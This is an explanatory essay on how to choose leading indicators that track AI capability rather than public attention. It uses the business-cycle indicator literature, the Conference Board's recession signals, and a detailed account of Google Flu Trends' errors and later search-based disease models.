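# Choosing leading indicators that track AI capability rather than public attention

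## What a leading indicator of AI capability has to do

A leading indicator of AI capability is a number that changes before AI systems become more capable, early enough for forecasters to use it as advance notice. Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests it properly, whether or not anyone uses or discusses it. Testers can't measure capability directly, so they run the system on some tasks and infer what else it can do. Forecasters therefore rely on indirect measures, such as purchases of AI chips, scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), the volume of requests that businesses send to AI models, job advertisements and Google searches. Some of these rise because AI systems have become more capable, and others because attention has grown. Attention means how much the public, the press and investors look at, search for or talk about AI. Most of the measures rise for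 both reasons, and the number alone rarely shows how much each contributed.

People who ask how fast AI is moving can mean what the best systems can do, how widely people use AI, or how much they talk about it. The best systems at a given time, and the companies that build them, are called the frontier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, attributes much of the confusion in AI forecasting to people confusing capability with deployment and with effects on society. Capability comes first, probably inside the company that built the system, and outsiders may not see it for some time. Use and its effects can follow decades later or almost at once. Productivity gains in American factories trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades,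 while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Public attention does not always track capability or use. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network of more than a million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), drew wide public attention. Security researchers then found exposed databases, and it emerged that people had directed most of the activity.

Whether AI use or capability matters depends on who is asking. A firm that sells training courses may care only about use. A government worried about cyberattacks has to care about capability, since a dangerous capability can do harm well before it is widespread.

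Proxies for AI capability are measured in different units. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. AI companies count and bill the input and output of language models in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often parts of words. Two measures of capability itself are widely used. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The evaluator METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

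### Where leading indicators come from

Economists faced the same difficulty in the 1930s, since "general business activity" is no easier to observe directly than AI capability. In December 1937, while the American economy was contracting sharply, a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) which statistics would give the first sign of recovery. Mitchell and Burns (1938) answered in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*. They took 487 monthly or quarterly series and marked the month in which each one turned up. They then set a reference date for every recovery, the month around which those upturns clustered, and counted how many months each series led or lagged that date in each recovery.

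In this scheme, a leading indicator is a series that usually turns before the quantity it is meant to track. A coincident indicator turns at about the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. The debts of failed businesses, which fall as conditions improve, turned nine months early on average, and industrial share prices seven months early. Factory employment was coincident, with an average lead of zero. The timing was tolerably consistent in 71 of the 487 series.

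Mitchell and Burns also wrote that a perfect indicator would cover half a century or more, lead every turn in business by the same interval (three months, "or better, six months"), move smoothly, swing widely enough for people to recognise the swings, and be related to business in a way that gave reason to trust the past pattern to hold. They found no series with all of these properties. Some of their examples of failure closely resemble problems with AI signals. Building permits jumped in the spring of 1929, a few months before the Depression, because New York builders were rushing to file plans ahead of a law that would limit building heights. Outside New York City, permits fell considerably. Railroad purchases had once shown a strong tendency to lead recoveries, but that tendency later disappeared.

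Moore (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*, a study first printed in 1950, tested the 21 series that Mitchell and Burns had trusted most against the next peak, in May 1937, and the next trough, in June 1938. Neither turn had been used to select the series. As a group they did reasonably well, with most of the 1938 upturns coming a few months before the trough, but individual series were much less reliable. Wholesale prices had led earlier recoveries by three months on average, but they turned up fourteen months after the 1938 trough. Eight of the 21 series had also shown an extra contraction between 1933 and 1935 that matched no recession.

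Choosing leading indicators is harder for AI capability than for business activity, for two reasons. First, there are fewer chances to test them. Business activity rises and falls, so each recession and recovery tests an indicator again, and the longest series in the 1938 study covered 21 recoveries. The capability of the best AI systems mostly goes up, so forecasters want warning of a change of pace, whether a speed-up, a slowdown or a jump in a particular skill. There have been few of these changes, and people disagree about when they happened. Second, any two things that both grow for several years will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

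### The recession that did not come

Even with decades of business cycles behind it, a well-regarded indicator can mislead for a long time. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes a Leading Economic Index (LEI) that combines ten data series, including factory hours, new unemployment claims, building permits, share prices, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and consumers' expectations. *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) reports that the LEI leads turning points in the economy by about seven months, and gives a rule for when it signals a recession. The index must have fallen over six months at an annualized rate steeper than a threshold (−4.4% at the time), and most of its components must have weakened too.

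The Leading Economic Index (LEI) began signaling a recession in the summer of 2022. That December, the Conference Board (2022) expected a recession around the start of 2023 and wrote that so large a drop "cannot be due to a fluke in the data". A year later, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) still forecast that output would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024. The Board didn't withdraw the signal until February 2024, when six of the index's ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The index itself had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, according to Reuters' *Leading Economic Index no longer signals US recession* (2024). The signal returned in September 2024, according to *Conference Board Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in September*, and again in the late summer of 2025, according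 to the Conference Board (2026).

No recession followed any of these warnings. NBER's chronology lists the last recession as February to April 2020, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) gives growth of 4.2% a year for the third quarter of 2026. Factory hours were falling and the interest-rate gap was negative, but the Conference Board's coincident index, built from jobs, incomes, sales and industrial output, kept rising. The components probably still measured what they always had, but their link to the whole economy had weakened.

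### How attention contaminates a signal

For AI the most worrying loose link is attention, and a small equation shows why. Let S be a signal such as search volume or revenue, C capability and A attention, the last two each on some fixed scale. Then

log S = bC + gA + error

The equation uses a logarithm because signals of this kind tend to grow multiplicatively. The coefficient b measures how strongly the signal responds to capability, and g measures how strongly it responds to attention. A forecaster observes the signal S and wants to estimate capability C, but usually leaves out attention A.

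Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = 0.2 and g = 0.9, so the signal S responds mostly to attention. Suppose also that capability C and attention A rose together for several years, one unit of each at a time. Log S then rose by 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 for each unit of capability. A forecaster who fits log S on C alone finds a slope of 1.1, and the fit looks excellent. From then on, the forecaster estimates the change in capability by dividing any change in log S by 1.1.

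If attention rises by one unit while capability stays the same, perhaps because of a celebrity endorsement or a stock-market listing, log S rises by 0.9, so the signal grows about two and a half times. The forecaster divides 0.9 by 1.1 and reports a 0.82-unit rise in capability that never happened. The forecaster can also miss most of a real advance. If a company makes a one-unit advance and tells nobody, log S rises by only 0.2, and the forecaster estimates a rise of 0.18 units.

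Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding A to the fit can correct it, but not while C and A move in lockstep, which is when the correction is most needed. Coefficients of 0.2 and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, or 1.1 and 0 then fit the past equally well, so the data cannot show how to divide the 1.1 between C and A. A backtest, which checks a forecasting method on past data left out of the fit, will not expose the problem if those data come from the same lockstep years. Forecasters can separate the two effects only by using periods when capability and attention moved differently, so a noisy launch of a mediocre model, or an advance that went unnoticed for months, can be more useful to them than years of smooth joint growth.

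The traditional defence is to pool many signals. Mitchell and Burns thought it unsafe to judge by one series or a few, and Sarma and colleagues recommend triangulating across several imperfect measures of AI. Averaging cancels errors that are independent of one another, but not an error that all the signals share. If ten signals each contain 0.9A, their average also contains 0.9A, so a dashboard of searches, headlines, share prices and app downloads may measure the same thing four times.

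Attention can also increase AI capability after a delay, because excitement attracts investment, which pays for the chips used to train better models. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, arguing that investors have their own money at stake. If they are right, a signal that largely reflects attention might still lead capability by a year or two. A forecaster can check each step in that process, but a rise in excitement this month would still not show that capability has already improved.

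### Five questions for every signal

A forecaster can put the same five questions to any candidate, whether it is a chip count or a search trend.

1. **What produces the number?** Somebody types a query, signs a purchase order, marks a test or fills in a survey, and the number records that act. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is said to measure. A count of job advertisements that mention AI has good construct validity as a measure of what employers write in advertisements. Whether it has any as a measure of capability is a separate matter, and one needs to know how the count comes about to judge.

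2. **Does it move before capability does?** What counts is the lead that remains after delays. The Conference Board's 2022 analysis has the LEI peaking 11 to 12 months before the economy on average, but adds that it can take up to six months to recognise a peak, which would use up half of the notice. A coincident signal may still earn its place through nowcasting, the estimation of a quantity's present value before its official measurement comes out. A lagging one can confirm what has already happened.

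3. **Does it move when only attention changes?** In the equation, this asks how large g is beside b. The way to find out is to look for moments when publicity surged and tested capability did not. Google skipped something like this check when it estimated flu from web searches, and for two years its estimates were mostly too high.

4. **Can its producer change it or game it?** Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Here the trouble is no longer attention: somebody has found a way to push S up directly, and b itself stops being stable. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, the state in which the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and that developers' efforts to score well wear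 benchmarks down too. They add that legal thresholds for training compute invite companies to game them. Producers also change numbers in good faith. The Conference Board (2026) recomputes the entire history of its indexes in an annual revision, so a backtest on today's figures uses data that no forecaster had at the time.

5. **Does it beat a persistence baseline?** A persistence baseline is the forecast that the latest known value, or its recent trend, will continue. It costs nothing, and for a quantity that grows as steadily as AI capability it is hard to beat. One simple score is 1 minus the indicator's average error divided by the baseline's. If the baseline misses by 5 points on some capability scale and the indicator by 4 (invented figures again), the score is 0.2 and the indicator has earned something. If the indicator misses by 6, the score is −0.2 and the forecaster would have done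 better without it.

The LEI shows how demanding the fifth question can be. In NBER's chronology, expansions since 1945 have lasted 64.2 months on average and contractions 10.3, so the economy has been expanding about 86% of the time. A forecaster who had written "the expansion continues" every month from the summer of 2022 would have beaten the index throughout. The same forecast would have given no warning in 2007, and people want an indicator to warn them of turns like that. A fair test therefore has to include changes of pace as well as the steady periods between them, and it has to use events that happen after the indicator is built. Mitchell and Burns were sure that someone could build an index that turned up several months before each recovery since the First World War, but they wanted to see it work over several future cycles before they would trust it.

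## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google Flu Trends was a public website where Google estimated flu levels from people's searches. It opened in November 2008 for the United States, grew to cover 29 countries, and closed in August 2015. Google used it for nowcasting, which meant estimating the current level of flu a week or two before the official figure came out. An official figure followed every American estimate, so anyone could compare the two, and several research teams did. In the previous section's equation, flu corresponds to capability C, worry about flu to attention A, and the share of searches about flu to the signal S.

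The official figure comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, doctors' practices and other health care providers report what share of their patients came in with flu-like symptoms, known as influenza-like illness (ILI), and the CDC publishes the percentage one to two weeks later. Google built its model to reproduce that percentage. The percentage is itself a proxy for flu, because it counts people who went to a doctor, and people go more readily when they are worried.

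### How Google chose its search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the original method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They counted how often people entered each of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, by week and by state. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week, because otherwise growth in the use of Google would have looked like a growing epidemic.

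They then tried each query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's figure:

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + error

Here I is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, Q is the query's share of all searches, and α is a fitted multiplier. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), a rescaling that keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%.

The CDC data covered 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007 in each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. Google fitted a model for each of 50 million queries in each region, or 450 million models. For each model, the team split the weeks into four parts, fitted the model on three, measured its correlation with the CDC's figures in the fourth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The team then ranked the queries by their average score across the regions.

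Finally, the team added queries together, starting from the top of the list. The combined share matched the test weeks best with 45 queries, so they kept those and fitted one α for the whole country. They checked the result on 42 further weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used to select the queries. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. The estimates were available about a day after the searches. On 3 March 2008, for example, the model indicated that flu in the mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, and the CDC's data later confirmed it.

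### High-school basketball

A model overfits when it matches coincidences in its training data that don't recur. Google's procedure was prone to this because it tested 50 million candidate queries against only 1,152 data points. Suppose that one unrelated query in 100,000 happened to rise and fall with flu over those years (an invented rate). There would then be 500 such queries for the 45 places in the model. Because flu levels in neighbouring weeks are similar and the nine regions have their flu seasons at roughly the same time, the data are also closer to four winters observed in nine places than to 1,152 independent observations.

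Searches about high-school basketball made the top 100 queries. The basketball and flu seasons both run through the American winter, so searches about basketball track flu even though the two are unrelated. "Oscar nominations" ranked 81st. Of the 55 queries just below the cutoff, 19 were unrelated to flu, and they made up more than half of that group's search volume. These queries dropped out because they happened to rank below the cutoff at 45, not because Ginsberg and colleagues removed them by hand. The team was somewhat reassured that the 45 remaining queries all concerned illness.

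That reassurance was weaker than it looked, because a query about illness can track winter rather than flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) broke down the original model's search volume by topic. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia, accounted for 42%, related diseases such as strep throat for 16%, antibiotics and cold remedies for 12% each, and symptoms of flu itself for 8%. Searches on all these topics rise together in an ordinary winter.

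The 42 weeks of fresh data could not expose the problem either, because they came from another ordinary winter, when queries that track winter also match flu levels. Google needed a flu outbreak outside the usual season to distinguish those queries from ones that track flu, but its five years of data contained none.

### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza A (H1N1), known as "swine flu", reached the United States. After an outbreak in Queens, New York, visits for influenza-like illness jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May. Google's national estimate stayed below the normal baseline from May to August.

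Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured Google's error for the whole country, the mid-Atlantic states and New York City. In the city's hospital emergency departments, 14.3% of visits were for ILI at the peak. Google's estimate, then available only for New York State as a whole, peaked at 1.4%. To compare whole outbreaks, Olson and colleagues added up the weekly share of visits above the normal baseline and did the same for Google's estimates. The table shows Google's total divided by the official total, so 1 would be correct.

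| Outbreak | United States | Mid-Atlantic | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Autumn 2009 (revised model) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Winter 2012–13 (revised model) | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.96 |

Google had relied on correlation to judge its model, but two studies found very different correlations for the spring wave. Cook and colleagues, a team from Google and the CDC, found a correlation of just 0.29 between the original model and the official figures. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Their periods differed slightly, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of the "tremendous media attention" in them. Those weeks may account for most of the gap, and they would also have been the most useful for studying how the model responds to attention. Even a correlation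 of 0.95 doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because correlation ignores size. In New York City, Google's estimate rose by only about 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the official figure, so it was useless as a measure of how severe the outbreak was, even though the two moved together.

The model failed partly because people searched differently. Cook and colleagues showed that searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking doctor visits through the pandemic, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short, and the original model relied heavily on queries of that kind. People may also use different words when they fall ill in summer. Searches for "swine flu" became popular, but the model excluded them because they had no history of matching the CDC's data. Publicity was enormous, but it did not inflate the estimate, which came out far too low because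 the link between the chosen searches and flu (b in the earlier equation) had changed.

Worry probably affected the CDC's figure, because people with fairly mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic than they did later. This may explain some of the gap between Google's figure and the CDC's, but far less than a factor of thirty.

Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009, after adding data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries instead of about 40. Flu symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume, and 72% of the queries contained the word "flu", up from 14%. The revised model tracked the autumn wave well nationally but was less reliable locally. In New York City, it put the rise and the peak three weeks too early.

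The revision removed much of the dependence on winter. But Google did this by moving towards searches that mention flu, which may have raised the model's sensitivity to attention, g, while repairing b. A healthy person who has just read a frightening news story is more likely to search for "flu symptoms" than for amoxicillin.

### Two years of overestimates

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that Google's estimate was above the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Few people noticed at first. The winter of 2011–12 was mild, so an estimate could be proportionally far too high and still be off by only about a percentage point. In the first week of 2012, for example, the CDC's figure was 1.74% and Google's was 2.86%.

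In February 2013, Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* reported that Google had drastically overestimated that winter's peak. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own later account, gives the figures for the worst weeks. The table shows the percentage of doctor visits that were for ILI. The last two columns show the results of experiments that Google ran afterwards. In the first, Google retrained the same model on data from 2003 to 2012. In the second, it used a different statistical method, ElasticNet, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting.

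| Week beginning | CDC | Google's live estimate | Retrained model | ElasticNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

By mid-January, Google's live estimate was 2.3 times the CDC's official figure. The CDC's figure had dropped after Christmas and then stayed roughly flat, while Google's climbed for three more weeks. Olson and colleagues found that Google had put the start of the season eight weeks too early for the country and eleven weeks too early for New York City. Google's estimates made the season by far the most severe in more than a decade, whereas the CDC called it "moderately severe". Even so, the estimates stayed highly correlated with official data throughout,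 with an R² of at least 0.86 at all three geographic levels.

New York City's emergency departments supplied figures with a delay of about a day, the same as Google's, so the search data had no speed advantage there. The emergency department figures also recorded actual patients.

### What two-week-old data could do

Even inaccurate estimates from Google could have been useful, so they should be compared with what a health official could have projected from the CDC's latest published figures alone. In another March 2014 analysis, Lazer and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the current share of visits for ILI, using weeks that they had not used for fitting. The mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Google's estimate alone, 0.311 for a model that used only old CDC data and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two sources.

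For the season of 2013–14 they gave the equations of both alternatives. Let F(t) be the CDC's figure for week t and G(t) Google's estimate. The model without Google was

F(t) = c₀ + c₁F(t−2) + c₂F(t−3) + c₃F(t−4) + a term for the week of the year

It starts from the official figures of two, three and four weeks ago and adjusts for the season: flu usually rises in early December, for instance, so a December estimate should be above the latest reading. The combined model was

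F(t) = c₀ + c₁G(t) + c₂F(t−2) + c₃[G(t−2) − F(t−2)] + c₄[G(t−3) − F(t−3)] + a term for the week of the year

The terms in square brackets are Google's recent errors. These errors persisted, so if Google's estimate was three points too high two weeks earlier, its current estimate was probably too high as well. The combined model learned how much to subtract from the current estimate.

On the score from the previous section, Google alone gets 1 − 0.486/0.311 = −0.56 against the model built from old CDC data, and the combined model gets 0.25. So the searches contained information that the old CDC data lacked, but using them alone gave worse estimates than using the old CDC data alone.

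Even the seasonal terms may be unnecessary. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) used the most recent CDC figure as the forecast, and this also beat Google. Their comparison runs from March 2007 to August 2015 and covers all three of Google's updates, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*.

Lazer and colleagues called the mistake "big data hubris", the often unspoken assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional measurement instead of adding to it. This is a little unfair to Google's staff, since Ginsberg and colleagues had written that their system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance. But it does describe how the model worked. Google trained it on the CDC's data and then left it to run, although the CDC's new weekly figures would have shown the error and helped to correct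 it. Forecasters of AI capability have no weekly official figure, so they would find a similar error harder to detect and correct.

### Why the estimates ran high

Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which they said led worried people who were not ill to search for flu terms. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could exaggerate the estimates. Google had installed a "spike detector" that discarded sudden jumps in a query. Google designed it for bursts of searches after a news story, which usually last three to seven days, and it missed a surge that lasted all season. Searches clearly rose, and a Google engineer, quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, wrote that Americans had made more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before.

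This explanation doesn't account for the overestimates that began more than a year earlier. Lazer and colleagues calculated that in the first week of 2012, before the alarming winter, Google's figure was already about 65% above the CDC's. Google supported its explanation with a chart of news coverage against prediction error, but the chart showed the error in percentage points, which makes the errors of a mild season look negligible. The chart's news coverage also seems to start only in 2010, which would leave out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when coverage was probably at least as heavy and the revised model did fairly well.

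That last point is weaker than it sounds, because Google had fitted the revised model to data from both scares up to September 2009, so the selection would have favoured queries that didn't surge during them. Only autumn 2009 was a real test, and the model passed it at the national level. The timing is a better argument, because a panic in one winter can't explain a run of overestimates that began sixteen months before it. The panic may well explain why the error grew so much in January 2013, when Google's figure was rising and the CDC's was not.

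Lazer and colleagues put more weight on what they called "algorithm dynamics", meaning changes that engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it. Google announced 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, so somebody who searched for general information about flu might be prompted to look up treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which could lead them to look up how flu differs from a cold. Such prompts increase flu searches even when the number of sick people stays the same. Because the flu model used a fixed relationship between searches and illness, its estimate would go up.

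The timing fits this explanation well, since the run of overestimates started about two months after the first of these reports. The researchers also found some direct evidence using Google Correlate, a public tool that finds search terms matching a given series. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, closely tracked the flu model's errors. Comparing a huge number of searches can produce coincidental matches, as it did with basketball in Google's original procedure, but coincidence is less likely here because the new features would have promoted these terms.

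Google's retraining experiment partly tests whether a lasting change to the search engine caused the error. If it had caused all of the error, a model trained on data that included 2011–12 should have corrected for some of it. Retraining cut the error for the week of 13 January 2013 from 6.04 to 3.69 points, or by about two fifths. The remaining error could be the effect of the news, or the model could have had too little data to learn from, since only one of the nine winters in the data came after the search engine changed.

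Data from an online service can become unreliable when the company changes the service, which Lazer's team called "blue team" dynamics, or when users deliberately manipulate the data, which it called "red team" dynamics. Political campaigns and businesses, for example, had learned to push their candidates or products up Twitter's lists of popular topics because journalists watched those lists. Lazer's team saw no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends, but Google still worried about users distorting the data. When the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately, and Google kept the list secret from then on. This protected the model from curious or mischievous searchers, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether Google's own changes had broken it.

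Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, suggested a further cause, that people search for something because others are searching for it. They used the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to describe how a new product spreads. In its standard form, with N searches so far out of an eventual total of m,

new searches = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

The coefficient p measures how readily people search independently, and q how strongly they respond to the searches of others. A high p gives a fast rise followed by a slow decline, while a high q gives a more symmetrical hump. Ormerod and colleagues fitted the curve to four episodes in which Google had greatly overestimated flu (the United States in 2012–13, and Germany, Switzerland and Belgium in 2008–09) and to four in which the estimates had looked accurate, one from each country. In all four countries, the overestimated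 episode had a smaller p and a larger q than the accurate one.

The pattern is consistent, but eight episodes are few, and the researchers picked them by looking at charts. The US episode they classified as accurate was 2011–12, a season in which Lazer and colleagues found errors of about 65%. Flu also spreads from person to person, so the search curve could have the shape that the Bass model attributes to imitation even if only ill people searched. The study therefore makes social searching plausible without showing that it caused the errors. Social searching is also compatible with the other two explanations, because news coverage prompts many people to search at once, and search suggestions, usually based on what others have typed, lead people to repeat those queries.

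Outsiders could not settle the matter because Google released neither its search terms nor its data on news coverage. Google also published a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years that actually held the 2008 model's estimates. Lazer and colleagues found the error but could confirm it only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. Google's staff also gave differing accounts of how often they updated the model. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated it every year, but Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that Google had updated it only once since the launch.

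### The last revisions and the closure

For the winter of 2013–14 Google retrained the model and began giving less weight to queries that rose with news coverage, and the errors shrank. According to Lazer and colleagues, the new version's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks in its first season, and it put the peak about 30% above the CDC's. Its mean absolute error was 0.211 points, against 0.233 for the model built from old CDC data and the time of year, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined model did far better, at 0.085, although thirty weeks were too few to be certain of even that improvement. The researchers also warned that this adjustment could make the model miss illness in a severe epidemic, when heavy news coverage and widespread illness occur together.

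Google accepted the main criticism in October 2014. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) acknowledged that the company had "significantly overpredicted" in 2012–13 and announced a US model that would incorporate CDC data throughout the season. The new model ran publicly for one winter. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop maintaining its own site and pass the search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital so that they could build their own models. Some later flu models corrected the faults described here.

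*Bring back Google Flu Trends* argues that public health gave up too easily on a method that can produce accurate estimates in real time, and that the official figures, which come from a sample of providers, have substantial problems of their own. The record partly supports this. The official share of visits probably rose with worry in the spring of 2009, and the combined model beat old CDC data alone in both comparisons. But both gains depended on using the CDC's figures to correct Google's.

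## Search data during Ebola and COVID-19, and improved flu models

Google Flu Trends might just have been a badly built model that another team could have improved. Search data from the Ebola outbreak in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 help show whether the problem extends beyond that model, because researchers could partly separate worry about the disease from the disease itself.

### Ebola: four cases and 26 million searches

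The United States confirmed its first case of Ebola on 29 September 2014 and had confirmed only four by the end of October. In the six weeks to 31 October, Americans searched Google for "Ebola" about 26.1 million times. Practically none of them had the disease, so nearly all of these searches reflected attention. In the earlier equation, C stayed close to zero while A rose sharply, so only g can explain the rise in S.

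Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, tested whether news coverage drove the searches. They counted the Ebola videos that Fox News and MSNBC put out each day, as a stand-in for all coverage, and compared them with daily tweets and with searches for "Ebola", "Ebola symptoms" and "Do I have Ebola". Their model comes from epidemiology, with news videos "infecting" people with interest:

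dS/dt = −βVS/N

dI/dt = βVS/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

In these equations, S is the number of people whom a video could still prompt to search, not a signal as before. I is the number about to search, R is the number who have searched and lost interest, N is the US population, and V is the number of videos that day. The coefficient β measures how strongly a video prompts searches, and 1/γ is the average delay before the search, about 0.7 days for "Ebola". The model accounts for boredom because the same number of videos produces fewer searches as S shrinks.

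At the start of the outbreak, each video was associated with about 22,000 searches for "Ebola" (95% confidence interval 17,000 to 31,000), 4,000 for "Ebola symptoms" and 25 for "Do I have Ebola". The model explained between 65% and 76% of the variance in each series. When the team fitted it to the first half of the data and predicted the second half, it explained 66% of the variance for "Ebola" but only 37% for "Do I have Ebola". A plain regression on the number of videos, with no boredom effect, explained 62% and 15%. The model fitted much worse when the team reversed it so that searches and tweets drove the news.

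The figure of 22,000 probably doesn't measure the effect of one extra broadcast, because other outlets were also covering Ebola and each new diagnosis must have prompted both videos and searches. Either way, search counts would have misled a forecaster who wanted to count patients. Even "Do I have Ebola" drew about 22,200 searches, more than 5,000 for every confirmed case, so a query that sounds as if a patient typed it can still reflect almost nothing but public attention.

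### Loss of taste and smell in 2020

Ebola was an extreme case because there was almost no disease for the searches to detect. Search data had a much better chance with COVID-19. Loss of smell is a distinctive symptom, and in 2020 several research groups proposed using searches about it to track new cases.

Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, checked the idea in Italy and the United States from 4 March to 25 August. For four separate weeks, they compared searches with new cases per million people across Italian regions and American states. As a control, they used searches about sight and hearing loss, which were not known symptoms. In Italy in the week of 11–17 March, the correlation with new cases was 0.91 for taste and 0.97 for smell. In the United States in the week of 1–7 April, it was 0.81 for taste and 0.74 for smell.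 The control searches had consistently low correlations in the United States and were too rare to analyse in Italy.

In the other weeks, the correlations were low or too uncertain to be useful, so the strong results alone would have made searches look like a better indicator than they were. Asseo and colleagues also calculated correlations for each country as a whole over overlapping 31-day windows. Italy's correlation declined gradually, while the American one fluctuated widely. American cases climbed again from mid-June to a peak on 17 July, but searches did not reflect the surge.

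People in the two countries heard about the symptom at different stages of their outbreaks. In Italy, searches were already rising before 16 March, when the media first reported its link with COVID-19, so many of the people searching were probably ill and puzzled. The United States had about 4,300 cases by that date, compared with Italy's 30,000, and its main rise in cases came after those reports. Over the whole period, the correlation between smell searches and news coverage was 0.50 in the United States and 0.17 in Italy.

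*Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Anosmia and Other COVID-19 Symptomatology* reports that searches for COVID-19 correlated more strongly with daily cases (0.893) than searches for smell loss did (0.524). This is weak evidence for the broader query, because when alarm and cases rise together, searches driven by alarm also correlate with cases.

The smell searches have better evidence in their favour. *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* (Toomre, Kandula and Shaman, 2023) found that searches for loss of smell or taste robustly led hospital admissions and deaths over several years. It also points out that reported cases undercount infections by varying amounts. Changes in that undercount may therefore explain some of the breakdown that Asseo and colleagues observed. The searches probably did contain information about the disease, but no fixed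 formula could have converted them into case numbers, even for six months.

### How ARGO corrects itself

A model can adjust to changes in the link between searches and illness by re-estimating that link every week. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents a flu model that does this. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", and an autoregression predicts a series from its own past values.

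ARGO starts from the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks, which capture both the recent level of flu and the season. It adds the current volume of 100 search terms, chosen because they had matched the CDC's figures in the past:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t−j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + error

Here y(t) is the logit of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week t, and Xᵢ(t) is the logarithm of the search volume for term i. The first sum runs over the previous 52 weeks and the second over the 100 terms. Unlike Google's original model, ARGO gives each term its own weight.

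That makes 152 weights plus a constant, and ARGO fits them to only 104 weeks of data. Ordinary regression breaks down with more weights than observations, because endless combinations fit the past perfectly. ARGO instead chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ (Σ |αⱼ| + Σ |βᵢ|)

The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets how severe it is. A term's weight drops to exactly zero unless it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. On average, 14 of the 100 search terms kept a nonzero weight each week. The early list of candidates included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", much like the basketball searches that Google had found, but the penalty often removed them.

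The last step is to refit the model every week on the most recent two years of data. When the CDC publishes a new figure, the oldest week drops out and all the weights can change. If a scare has inflated some searches, they will match the new figure poorly, and the next fit will give them less weight.

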